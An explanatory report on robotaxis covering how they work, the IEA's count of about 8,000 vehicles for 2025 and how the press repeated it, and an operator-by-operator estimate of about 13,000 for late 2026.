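# The IEA's count of about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide

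## What is a robotaxi, and how does it work?

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers on demand and drives itself within a set area, with no human responsible for the driving. People book one on a phone, much as they would an Uber, and in the most developed services the driver's seat stays empty. All robotaxis in commercial service, where the public pays for rides, are battery-electric, meaning they run only on a battery charged from outside the car. This is why they appear in the statistics of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use. The IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of its yearly report on electric cars, put the world fleet at 8,000 cars in around 20 cities after growth in 2025.

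A few companies run nearly all robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, dominates the American market. Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine. Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of self-driving cars and trucks, offers paid rides in several of the country's largest cities. WeRide, also Chinese, makes driverless buses and street sweepers as well as robotaxis. Tesla, the American carmaker, opened a service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Zoox, owned by Amazon, builds its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

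### Automation levels

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere a human could). The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering standards body SAE International first issued in 2014.

Level 2 is driver assistance in which the system steers and controls speed while a human must supervise at all times. According to the IEA, about half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had it, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. Most of these systems combine adaptive cruise control with lane-keeping, require hands on the wheel and work mainly on highways. A more capable version, which the industry calls Level 2+, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but they must still be ready to take full control immediately. In 2025, 10% of the cars sold in China and 6% of those sold in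 the United States had Level 2+.

At Level 3 the driver may look away, and the manufacturer is legally responsible while the system is on, but the driver must take over when the system signals. Mercedes-Benz was the first to sell such a system, in 2021. It worked in dense traffic and good weather on some German and American motorways, at up to 95 km/h, and gave the driver ten seconds' warning before they had to take over. Mercedes dropped it from its updated models in early 2026.

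A driverless taxi needs Level 4 automation, which does all the driving within defined conditions and brings the car to a safe stop without human help. A good Level 2 car can look the same to a passenger, since it may cross a whole city without the driver touching anything. The difference shows when the system makes a serious mistake. A system that did so once every 5,000 miles would be a decent Level 2 product with an attentive driver to catch the mistakes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts its fleet's mileage at more than four million miles a week. Over that distance, the same system with nobody at the wheel would make more than 800 uncaught mistakes a week. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls upgrading a driver-assistance system to full autonomy "a false summit". Waymo has an interest in that view, because Tesla is attempting roughly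 this, but the calculation holds regardless of that interest.

The "defined conditions" for a Level 4 system are the streets, speeds, hours and weather in which it may drive. Together they make up its operating area, which engineers call the "operational design domain". This area can be tiny. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a feature for one neighbourhood in good weather, so a Level 4 label alone doesn't establish how much of a city a car can cover.

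An operating area can also shrink. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 American service areas. In November 2026 California regulators banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the country. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reported that one of the cars had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

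### One ride, step by step

The rider enters a pick-up point and a destination in an app. The operator's dispatch software checks that both lie inside the operating area, picks a free car nearby and sends it the trip. The rider unlocks the car with the phone, gets in and starts the ride.

The car has to know where it is more exactly than satellite positioning can manage between tall buildings. Waymo's cars compare what their sensors detect with a detailed three-dimensional map of the street, including its lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, which the company recorded before it opened the service. Because these permanent features are already mapped, the onboard computer has more capacity for whatever is new or moving. Waymo calls the map a "prior", a term from statistics for what one assumes before looking at new evidence. If the map shows an open lane but the cameras show a detour, the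 software can go by the cameras.

A robotaxi detects its surroundings with three kinds of sensor. Cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, which gives the three-dimensional shape and position of objects by day or night. Radar measures how fast objects are moving, and it works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Software then matches each lidar measurement to the corresponding pixels in the camera images, a process called sensor fusion. This produces a list of objects, such as a van, two cyclists and a row of cones, with their exact positions.

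Other road users may move before the car reaches them, so the software predicts what they will do over the next few seconds, such as whether a van will pull out or a person at the kerb will cross. It uses these predictions to generate a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point along it.

In Waymo's cars, a separate program called a validation layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. The program blocks any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The car then sends approved trajectories to the steering, motor and brakes as commands. It repeats the whole cycle, from sensing to command, many times a second until it reaches the destination.

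If a sensor fails or a snowstorm starts, the software may be unable to keep driving. A Level 2 system would rely on the driver to take over. A Level 4 system has to bring the car to what *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the trade association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, calls a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over and stopping. If the car cannot start again by itself, the operator sends someone. Waymo tells its riders that roadside staff will arrive within a few minutes and drive them to their destination.

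### Many sensors or cameras alone

Robotaxis usually combine cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps, as Waymo's do. Baidu's cars also carry lidar, and *World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that simulate their surroundings, describes combining camera, lidar and radar data as routine in production driving systems. Tesla is the main exception. It removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022 (Electrek, 2026), and its robotaxis in Austin use only cameras to drive.

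Using several types of sensor helps because they fail in different conditions. Low sun can wash out a camera image without affecting lidar, and fog that scatters light hardly affects radar. If two of the three still work, the car can at least get to the side of the road. This matters far more at Level 4 than at Level 2, where the driver watches the road as the backup.

Tesla's best-known reply is that people drive with two eyes and a brain, so a car with cameras and enough computing power should be able to drive too. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* traces Tesla's 2016 break with the rest of the field to this idea. Human drivers show that images contain enough information for driving, but not that today's software can extract it reliably enough to go without a backup. It is also unclear why a car should be limited to human senses if a laser can measure a distance that a camera has to estimate.

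Elon Musk's more technical objection is that sensors can conflict. "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" he asked in a 2021 post quoted in *Tesla All In for Computer Vision*. A second sensor can make a system worse if it produces false alarms, for instance if the car brakes hard for a radar echo from a bridge. This was a serious problem when systems relied on hand-written rules to settle such conflicts. It is less of a problem for a model that learns from millions of examples how far to trust each sensor in each situation, as Waymo's now does.

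Waymo and similar companies first map a new city by sending out cars with safety operators, employees who can take over or stop the car. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, says this can take months per city and that the maps then need constant updating. Tesla claims that its software needs no prior map and can drive anywhere. If that holds at Level 4, Tesla could expand much faster than anyone else. Tesla had not shown this by May 2026, when the IEA noted that the company had not yet gained Level 4 approval. Cameras are also cheaper than lidar, though Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Electrek that the price of Waymo's hardware has fallen drastically with each generation.

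### From hand-written rules to learned models

Each step of a ride used to have its own program, such as one to find pedestrians, another to track cars and another to plan, with many rules that engineers wrote by hand. *SpaRC-AD* (2025), a paper on combining radar with cameras, says that this arrangement loses information between stages and lets errors accumulate from one stage to the next. For example, if the first program reports "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, standing", the planner never learns that the pedestrian is looking at a phone with one foot off the kerb, because the report has no field for those details.

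The alternative is to let a neural network learn what to pass on. In the purest form, one big model takes in raw sensor data and puts out driving actions, as the safety engineer Philip Koopman describes in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* Engineers call this end-to-end learning. During training, the software compares the model's driving with a good example and sends the error backward through the whole network, so that every part adjusts to improve the final result.

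Tesla scrapped its older code for such a design a few years ago. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says this was because human judgement is hard to write down as rules. In one of his examples, reported by Teslarati, a car must choose between driving through a puddle and briefly using an empty oncoming lane to go round it. Any rule for this would need endless exceptions, but recordings of human drivers contain thousands of examples of people making the choice.

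Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* shows that Waymo no longer runs on hand-written rules, though people often assume it does. In 2024 Waymo published EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini that turns camera images directly into driving plans. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a paper on a Waymo dataset of rare driving situations, lists EMMA among a growing number of planners based on large language models. EMMA handled complicated scenes well, but it needed a lot of computing power and was poor at judging where objects were.

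Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the compromise the company uses in its cars. One component quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data so that the car can react to sudden events, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. A slower component, a vision-language model trained with Gemini, interprets the scene as a whole. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, the fast component may find the lane beside it clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round. A third component uses both results to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Waymo trains all three together, end to end. The full models are too big for a car's computer, so the company then trains smaller ones to imitate them.

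Much of the practice happens in simulation. Waymo (2026) describes a learned simulator that generates camera and lidar images of events too rare or too dangerous to stage, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way. The simulated traffic has to react to what the car does, because in a replayed recording the other vehicles would follow their recorded paths even if the car swerved into them.

Both camps now use learned models, and the dispute has narrowed to how much structure to keep around them. Waymo keeps the validation layer and separate components that engineers can test one by one. It told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Tesla and the British start-up Wayve expect one large network to work better in the end, as simple designs with more data and computing power have elsewhere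 in AI. Understanding AI suspects that both sides exaggerate the contrast, and points out that Wayve's own diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system".

Learned models still mishandle some unusual situations. In August 2026 Waymo gave a police officer's hand signals as its example of a scene where the vision-language model helps. In November it recalled all its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The remedy was a software update, so the cars did not have to leave the road.

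### What remote assistance staff can and cannot do

Robotaxis also depend on staff whom passengers never see. In remote assistance, these staff respond to queries from a car or suggest a path, but do not continuously drive it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written for the self-driving truck company Aurora, summarises a 2023 industry guideline that limits the term "remote assistance" to information and advice. Under the guideline, the software on board remains responsible for every manoeuvre.

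When a robotaxi reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern, its software may be unable to tell which lane is closed. The car then sends a request to a member of staff, who views live images from its cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what its sensors have detected, rewinds the recording if necessary, and marks the closed lane. In harder cases, staff can draw a path for the car, even one that uses a private driveway, which the software would normally avoid. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a truck on a narrow, obstructed street. The software may still reject the path or wait, and in that example it waited until a cyclist had passed.

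Waymo says that its staff cannot steer the cars and do not watch them continuously, and that the software resolves most of its requests for help before anyone answers. The company does have too few staff on duty to drive the cars remotely. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time, for some 3,000 cars and 400,000 rides a week. That comes to about 11,800 working hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride, even if no one ever sat idle.

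For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the product of a 2026 inquiry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often staff step in, and all seven refused to answer. Waymo says the raw number of requests would mislead because so many resolve themselves. Publishing the number of answered requests as well would address that concern, so it hardly justifies withholding both figures.

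The rules for remote staff also differ between companies. Zoox's staff, whom it calls "tacticians", may only advise. Waymo has a tool with which specially trained staff could move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h), though by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla told the senator in its letter that, as a last resort, its staff may take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). According to Changing Lanes, a newsletter on transport, Baidu and WeRide employ remote operators who can drive the cars, but details are scarce.

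All seven companies assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's has failed to do so at least once. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car wrong information. This is not very surprising, because software can check a suggested path against a cyclist its sensors detect, but it cannot easily check the answer to a question it could not answer itself.

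Remote help can also come too late. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in 2026, a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are built to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they also sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and cars stood still in the streets.

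Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car waiting for help has Level 4 automation if it keeps moving safely or pulls over, but is arguably better described as Level 3 if it just stops in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

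## What did the IEA report, and when was the figure true?

The count comes from the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*, its yearly report on electric vehicles, published in May 2026. The count takes up one sentence in a few pages on robotaxis, within a chapter on car technology. The IEA wrote that the fleet "more than doubled" in 2025 to reach 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities worldwide. It added that commercial services ran mainly in China and the United States, that Dubai and Abu Dhabi also had them, and that companies had begun testing in Europe, Japan and Korea.

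The figure of 8,000 is for 2025. It most likely refers to the end of the year, since the fleet reached that level through the year's growth, but the IEA gave no exact date. A few months' difference matters more here than in most car statistics because the fleet was growing so quickly. It more than doubled to 8,000 during the year, so it must have started below 4,000 and gained over 330 cars a month on average. At that pace, a count from September would be about 1,000 lower than one from December, and a count from February 2026 would be several hundred higher.

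The IEA also gave two figures for the number of cities. Next to the fleet count it wrote "around 20", but elsewhere in the chapter and in the executive summary it said that driverless taxis were operating commercially in "more than 20". The difference is probably not a mistake, because "around 20" goes with the 2025 fleet, while "more than 20" describes the situation at the time of writing. A note under the IEA's chart of cities dates its 2026 number to March, and a few new cities in early 2026 would be enough to explain the difference.

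### From the May report to the November headlines

The French news agency AFP used the count on 7 June 2026 in a story about robotaxi trials in Europe, which ran in Vietnam as Tuoi Tre News' *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026). AFP credited the IEA and gave the correct year, but it placed all 8,000 cars in China and the United States, although the IEA's total was global and included some cars in the Gulf. AFP also changed "around 20 cities" to "more than two dozen major cities". The scale on the IEA's chart stops at 25 cities, so that wording is hard to justify even for March 2026.

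AFP's story also contained good evidence that the count was already out of date. It gave current fleets of around 3,000 cars for Waymo, a similar number for Apollo Go, 1,700 for Pony.ai and 1,000 for WeRide. Those four fleets alone total about 8,700 cars.

In August, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) again dated the 8,000 correctly to 2025 but called it the "commercial" fleet. In its sentence about the cars, the IEA used that word only for the pilots of earlier years. Salvador's wording implies that the count excludes test cars, which the IEA never said.

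By November, the figure was being reported without its year. *Robotaxi* (2026), a short Greek item published by Cedar News on 17 November, had a headline saying that robotaxis had reached 8,000 worldwide and that trials had started in Europe. Cedar News credited another Greek outlet, Makedonika Nea. The headline may well have originated with an AFP story from June that combined the same two pieces of news, though nothing in the item proves this. Anyone who saw the headline would have taken the figure as current, but it was more than ten months old. Waymo alone had grown to roughly 4,000 cars by October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

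The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the agency's main yearly report on energy as a whole, came out on 19 November, two days after that headline, so it cannot have been the source. It is unclear whether the report repeats or updates the robotaxi count. The press does not seem to have reported a newer IEA count since, so the one from May is the latest known.

### What the IEA discloses about its method

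The IEA credits its count of cities to the Self-Driving Vehicle Tracker, a database kept by the news company Bloomberg. The IEA defines a city as having a commercial robotaxi service if members of the public can pay for a ride and the car does not need a safety operator on board.

It gives no such information about the cars. The 8,000 has no source beside it and no definition of a robotaxi. The IEA normally links to its sources in the text, but the nearest link leads to a press release from WeRide and Uber about a single service. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues, 2026), an article from the consultancy BCG, supplied the chapter's range for 2035 but contains no count of the present fleet. Bloomberg's tracker could be the source, but the IEA credits it only for the cities.

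This leaves open whether the total includes cars with safety operators. The definition of a commercial service would exclude them, but the IEA applied that definition to cities. Once a city qualifies, a company can still use safety operators in some of its cars there, for example while preparing to open a new district. The definition matters for Tesla, which carried paying passengers in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the car. Tesla calls these cars robotaxis, but they did not yet make up a commercial service under the IEA's definition.

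It is also unclear whether the 8,000 includes test cars. The IEA's chart separately lists dozens of pre-commercial projects, so a count of every test car in the world would cover far more than 20 cities. The IEA therefore probably left out places that had only tests, but it may have included test cars in cities that also had a paid service.

Even this reading is hard to reconcile with the number of cities Baidu serves. According to AFP, Baidu's Apollo Go had cars in 27 Chinese cities and Dubai by June 2026. This is more cities than the IEA gave for the whole industry, and it is unlikely that most of them were added after December. The IEA may have left out Baidu's cars in cities where the service did not yet meet the definition. Or it may have taken the numbers of cars and cities from different sources, in which case some of the 8,000 cars were outside the "around 20 cities". The second explanation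 seems likelier, since companies tend to announce a fleet total and seldom break it down by city.

### Other counts for the end of 2025

Two other estimates for 2025 are lower than the IEA's. The market research firm Berg Insight put the world fleet at 6,500 at the end of the year, according to Malinga's *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (2026). The IEA's figure is 23% higher. *The global fleet of self-driving taxis is expected to exceed 3 million* (gmt8press, 2026) reports that analysts at the bank Macquarie put the fleet at around 7,000.

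Rounding could explain part of that gap, since the IEA's count might have been as low as 7,500 if it rounded to the nearest thousand. Timing could explain more of it. The gap of 1,500 cars equals about four and a half months of growth at the average pace of 2025, so a source from early 2026 would give a higher number even if both figures were correct.

The companies' own figures provide a rough check on these totals. Waymo had about 2,500 robotaxis in November 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide each had more than 1,000 by the end of the year, which makes about 4,500 together. A world total of 8,000 leaves roughly 3,500 for Baidu and everyone else. Macquarie's total leaves 2,500, and Berg Insight's leaves 2,000. All three remainders should be a few hundred lower, because Waymo was still adding cars and had some 3,000 by February 2026.

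Whether 3,500 is plausible depends mostly on Baidu, which reports its ride counts more regularly than its fleet size. In May 2025 it reported more than 1,000 driverless cars, and by the end of October it was reporting over 250,000 driverless rides a week. In February 2026, Waymo reported 400,000 weekly rides with about 3,000 cars, or about 19 rides per car per day. At that rate, Baidu would have needed about 1,900 cars for its October rides, or about 3,000 if each car averaged 12 rides a day.

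The higher number fits AFP's June 2026 report that Apollo Go's fleet was about as large as Waymo's. But Baidu had had another six months to grow by then, so 3,000 is probably near the top of the range for December. The calculation covers only driverless rides, so it leaves out any cars with safety operators and any waiting in depots to enter service.

If Baidu had 3,000 cars, the IEA's total leaves about 500 for the small operators, which include Tesla and Zoox in the United States and the ride-hailing company Didi and the carmaker SAIC in China. That seems reasonable. If Baidu had 1,900, the small operators would need about 1,600 cars between them, which is hard to believe when WeRide, one of the industry's leaders, had only just passed 1,000. Berg Insight's total leaves too few cars for the small operators, with almost none left even if Baidu had only 1,900.

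The IEA's figure of 8,000 is therefore possible, but it looks like the upper end of what the companies' figures support. It is easiest to reach by including cars with safety operators or cars added in early 2026. A better guess for the number of driverless cars carrying paying passengers on 31 December 2025 is closer to 7,000.

### Was Uber already offering robotaxis?

The IEA's statement about ride-hailing companies in the same chapter is harder to defend. The agency wrote that companies "such as Uber, Lyft and Bolt" had partnered with developers of self-driving technology but were not yet offering commercial services. It added that many of these partnerships aimed to launch in 2026 and 2027.

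Uber had already been offering such rides for more than a year. It began matching customers with Waymo's cars in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June. Customers ordered an ordinary Uber, and those who were sent a Waymo paid the usual fare and rode with nobody in the driver's seat. In November 2025 WeRide's cars in Abu Dhabi also began carrying Uber customers without a safety operator. All three services meet the IEA's definition of commercial. The WeRide press release that the IEA linked to in the preceding paragraph has "first commercial robotaxi service" in its web address, next to Uber's name.

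The IEA would have a stronger case with Uber's Las Vegas service, but in May that service did not yet count as commercial under the IEA's definition because its cars had human supervisors on board. Uber launched it in 2026 with Motional, a self-driving company controlled by the carmaker Hyundai, and the chapter also links to the launch announcement. *Uber and Motional robotaxis go fully driverless in Las Vegas* (Leggett, 2026) reported that Uber's customers could not get a car without a supervisor until December 2026. The IEA could not have included Baidu's driverless cars in Dubai among Uber's services either, because they joined Uber's app only in August, according to *Uber launches Baidu's fully driverless Apollo Go in Dubai* (Leggett, 2026).

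The IEA may have meant that Uber had no robotaxi service of its own. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo supplies the cars and the driving software, while Uber finds the customers and manages the fleet's charging and cleaning. That distinction would be fair, but the IEA did not make it, so a reader would conclude that nobody could yet get a robotaxi through Uber.

The mistake does not necessarily affect the figure of 8,000. A Waymo car in Atlanta belongs to Waymo's fleet whichever app the passenger uses, so a count based on developers' fleets would include it anyway. Anyone who adds up announcements from both developers and ride-hailing companies is more likely to get the total wrong, because they can count the same car twice, once under Waymo and once under Uber.

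## How many robotaxis are on the road in late 2026?

The best estimate for autumn 2026 is about 13,000 robotaxis, some 60% more than the 8,000 the IEA counted for 2025, though anything from 11,000 to 14,000 is plausible. Most of the uncertainty comes from Baidu, which does not publish the size of Apollo Go's fleet. Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide alone have more than 9,000 cars between them.

### Counting operator by operator

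The figure for Waymo comes from press reports. DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* on 19 October that the company had 4,000 cars. A day later, Herger (2026) put the number at 4,000 to 4,500 in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*.

A breakdown by city from 1 September fits the lower figure better. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) reproduces it from Bloomberg: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and smaller fleets elsewhere, including a few dozen each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Herger calculates a total of at least 3,800. The minimums for all the cities except those last four add up to 3,600, so Herger's total is about right, and 4,000 by mid-October is easy to believe.

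Pony.ai and WeRide are publicly traded and publish their own counts. Pony.ai's *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter Ended 30 September 2026* (2026) lists 2,768 robotaxis on that date. WeRide's *Unaudited Financial Results for the Third Quarter Ended 30 September 2026* (2026) lists more than 2,300 on 31 October, up 26% in three months. WeRide also reports a "Level 4 fleet" of about 4,100, but that figure includes driverless buses and street sweepers, so using it as a robotaxi count would overstate the total by about 1,800.

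Apollo Go's fleet size can only be inferred from indirect evidence. AFP's comparison with Waymo in June implies around 3,000 cars. On 3 November, *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) still called Apollo Go the largest operator in China. If that means the largest fleet, Apollo Go must have more than Pony.ai's 2,768 cars, but journalists may just be repeating an old description.

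The distance Apollo Go's cars drove suggests a lower number. *Baidu's Q3 Results* (Yang, 2026) reports about 34 million autonomous kilometres for the third quarter. Waymo drives about 50 million miles (80 million km) a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), or roughly 220 km per car per day. At that pace, Apollo Go would have needed about 1,700 cars. Its cars may well drive less per day than Waymo's, and the calculation leaves out any car that was parked all quarter. So 1,700 is a minimum, and Baidu probably has close to 3,000 cars.

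That leaves Tesla, Zoox, Didi, SAIC and a few others. Together they had perhaps 500 cars at the end of 2025, if Baidu had 3,000 by then. A range of 500 to 1,500 for late 2026 covers anything from no growth to a tripling. The range is a guess, but even a large error in it would matter less than the uncertainty about Baidu.

| Operator | June 2026, from AFP | Autumn 2026 | Date of newer figure | Source of newer figure |
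|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 3,000 | 4,000–4,500 | 19–20 October | DiMauro; Herger |
| Apollo Go | similar to Waymo | 1,700–3,000 | third quarter | estimate from distance driven and AFP's comparison |
| Pony.ai | 1,700 | 2,768 | 30 September | Pony.ai |
| WeRide | 1,000 | over 2,300 | 31 October | WeRide |
| Tesla, Zoox, Didi, others | not given | 500–1,500 | autumn | rough allowance |
| **Total** | **about 8,700** | **about 11,300–14,100** | | |

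The June column is probably a little low. Huxiu's *Pony.ai* (2026) reports that WeRide had more than 1,800 cars on 31 July. If AFP's figure of 1,000 for early June were right, WeRide would have added more than 800 cars in eight weeks and then only about 500 in the next three months. AFP more likely used a milestone from around the new year, when WeRide passed 1,000.

The autumn column is also slightly out of date. Pony.ai alone added nearly 300 cars a month between June and September, so the world total in early December is probably several hundred higher than the table's figure.

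### Built, licensed or carrying passengers

These figures are all fleet sizes reported by companies. Fewer cars pick up paying customers on a given day, and Baidu's fleet in Wuhan shows how much the two numbers can differ.

Wuhan had been Apollo Go's largest driverless service. On 31 March 2026, a system failure left 80 to 100 of its cars stopped in traffic, and Baidu suspended the whole service there the next day. *Apollo Go's Hundred Days Stranded in Wuhan* (2026), from the news site ifeng, found most of the cars still parked in July, under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. A month earlier, AFP had put Apollo Go level with Waymo, so its comparison probably included many idle cars.

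Service came back in August, but only in some outlying districts. According to FintecDaily's *Users Find Apollo Go Cars Available in Parts of Wuhan* (2026), people in one of them, Caidian, could place an order but waited a long time without a car accepting it. In late November, Huxiu's *Can the Wuhan Robotaxi Model Go Nationwide?* (2026) reported that local officials were still describing road tests in another district as preparation for a phased return of the paid service. Counting every car Baidu owns, rather than only those in service, would add most of the Wuhan cars.

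Cars can also leave the factory long before the public can ride in them. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after the Wuhan failure and resumed them in July. According to Sina's *Why Are XPeng and Geely Speeding Up Their Entry?* (2026), XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, built its first production robotaxi in May and began internal test rides in July. It plans to open its service only in 2027. Until then, XPeng's cars count as robotaxis built but not as robotaxis for hire.

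WeRide's accounts suggest that it, too, has many cars doing little paid work. Its robotaxi revenue passed 100 million yuan in the third quarter, but more than 90% came from abroad, leaving at most about 10 million yuan from China. WeRide says its Chinese robotaxis average 21 rides a day. Pony.ai's newest cars in Shenzhen earned about 15 yuan a ride in February, according to figures quoted by Huxiu. At that rate, 10 million yuan would pay for 21 rides a day in only about 350 cars. WeRide has some 600 robotaxis in the Middle East, so most of its other 1,700 should be in China.

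Some of this gap could have an innocent explanation. Local partners may keep most of the fares, or WeRide may be discounting heavily to win customers. The simplest explanation is that the average of 21 rides covers only the cars in regular service, and that many others are being tested, waiting for permits or held in reserve.

Robotaxi services also differ in whether a safety operator is in the car and whether passengers pay. Pony.ai began offering paid rides to the public in Zagreb, Croatia, in April 2026, with safety operators in the cars. It began rides without them in September, but only for invited passengers. When Zoox opened in Las Vegas in 2025, nobody from the company was in the car, and rides were free.

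A strict count would include only driverless cars in regular paid service. Counting 1,700 cars for Apollo Go and about 950 for WeRide (all 600 in the Middle East plus 350 in China) would lower the estimate from 13,000 to a little over 10,000. Excluding cars that still carry a safety operator would probably bring it just below 10,000. A similar count for the end of 2025 gave about 7,000, so the fleet has grown a lot by either definition.

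### Should Tesla's cars count?

Tesla is the hardest operator to classify because it has used the name Robotaxi for very different services. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it began carrying customers in the summer of 2025, an employee sat in the driver's seat and supervised the software. That is Level 2 automation, so those cars should not count in any total. In Austin, the driver's seat was empty but a safety operator rode along, so those cars count only in a total that includes cars with safety operators.

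In January 2026 Tesla began running a few of its Austin cars with no employee inside, and it is harder to decide whether to count these. Tesla still lacked Level 4 approval in May. It is unclear whether the company has gained approval since, or what share of its cars now runs without staff. But the IEA's definition of a commercial service does not mention approval, and a Tesla that carries paying customers with no employee inside appears to meet it.

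It seems reasonable to count Tesla's cars that run without an employee on board, because the passenger has no one there to take over, and other companies' cars are counted without anyone auditing how well they handle emergencies. A company could remove its employee before the system can reliably handle emergencies by itself, and limit the risk by running a few cars on easy streets while remote staff watch closely. That is a good reason to doubt how quickly Tesla can expand, but a weaker reason to leave those cars out of the count.

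Stumpf wrote in October that Tesla "isn't close to matching Waymo's current scale", so including or excluding its robotaxi service probably changes the world total by only hundreds of cars. The total would change completely only if it included customers' own Teslas, which Elon Musk has long said will become robotaxis through a software update. Counting every car that might one day get such an update would add millions, but those cars are only Level 2 today.

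### Rides, distance and cities

Fleet size is a poor measure of how much use people get from the cars. Among the companies that publish a total, Waymo clearly gives the most paid rides, with more than 500,000 a week according to Stumpf. The actual number may be much higher. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses data from the state regulator to show that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone in September. Waymo has more than 2,100 cars there, so each car gave at most about 24 rides a day on average. If Waymo's cars elsewhere were as busy, the company would be giving up to 670,000 rides a week.

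Herger suggests a much higher number, around 4 million rides a month. Each car would have to complete 33 rides a day, well above Waymo's rate in its busiest state. The estimate seems to go wrong by starting from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area. The regulator counted 1.53 million in September for all of California, including rides in more than 900 cars in Los Angeles.

The Chinese companies are harder to rank by rides. Baidu's figure of 250,000 driverless rides a week dates from October 2025, before it lost most of its Wuhan service. Baidu later reported that its driverless rides in Shenzhen grew by about 170% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Huxiu points out that Baidu didn't disclose its Shenzhen fleet size or the number of rides per car, so the growth could come from busier cars or from more cars.

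Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen averaged 23 rides a day in February, close to Waymo's rate in California and WeRide's 21. A robotaxi in a good district seems to give about as many rides in China as in the United States. The Shenzhen average covers only one model generation in one city in one month. Applying it to all 2,768 of Pony.ai's cars would give about 446,000 rides a week, not far behind Waymo, but that is probably too high because the company has just begun deploying cars in Hangzhou, Chongqing and part of Zhuhai, and new cities rarely start out that busy.

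Some of Pony.ai's growth also comes from selling cars. *Pony.ai's Third-Quarter Revenue Rises 75.2%* (Yang, 2026) explains that partners buy the robotaxis, put them into service and pay Pony.ai a technology fee over the life of each car. Pony.ai can book revenue from a delivery before the car has carried a paying passenger, so revenue is not a good substitute for the missing ride totals either.

Waymo's lead over Baidu is larger in distance driven than in fleet size. Waymo drives about 80 million km a quarter, compared with 34 million for Baidu's Apollo Go. All of Waymo's distance is driverless, whereas Baidu's "autonomous" kilometres can include driving with a safety operator. FintecDaily reports that about 240 million of the 350 million km Apollo Go had accumulated by its second-quarter results were driverless.

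However, distance driven can rise while the number of rides falls. In California, Waymo drove 18% further in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and its cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were preparing to serve new areas. The miles without passengers may still give the software useful driving experience.

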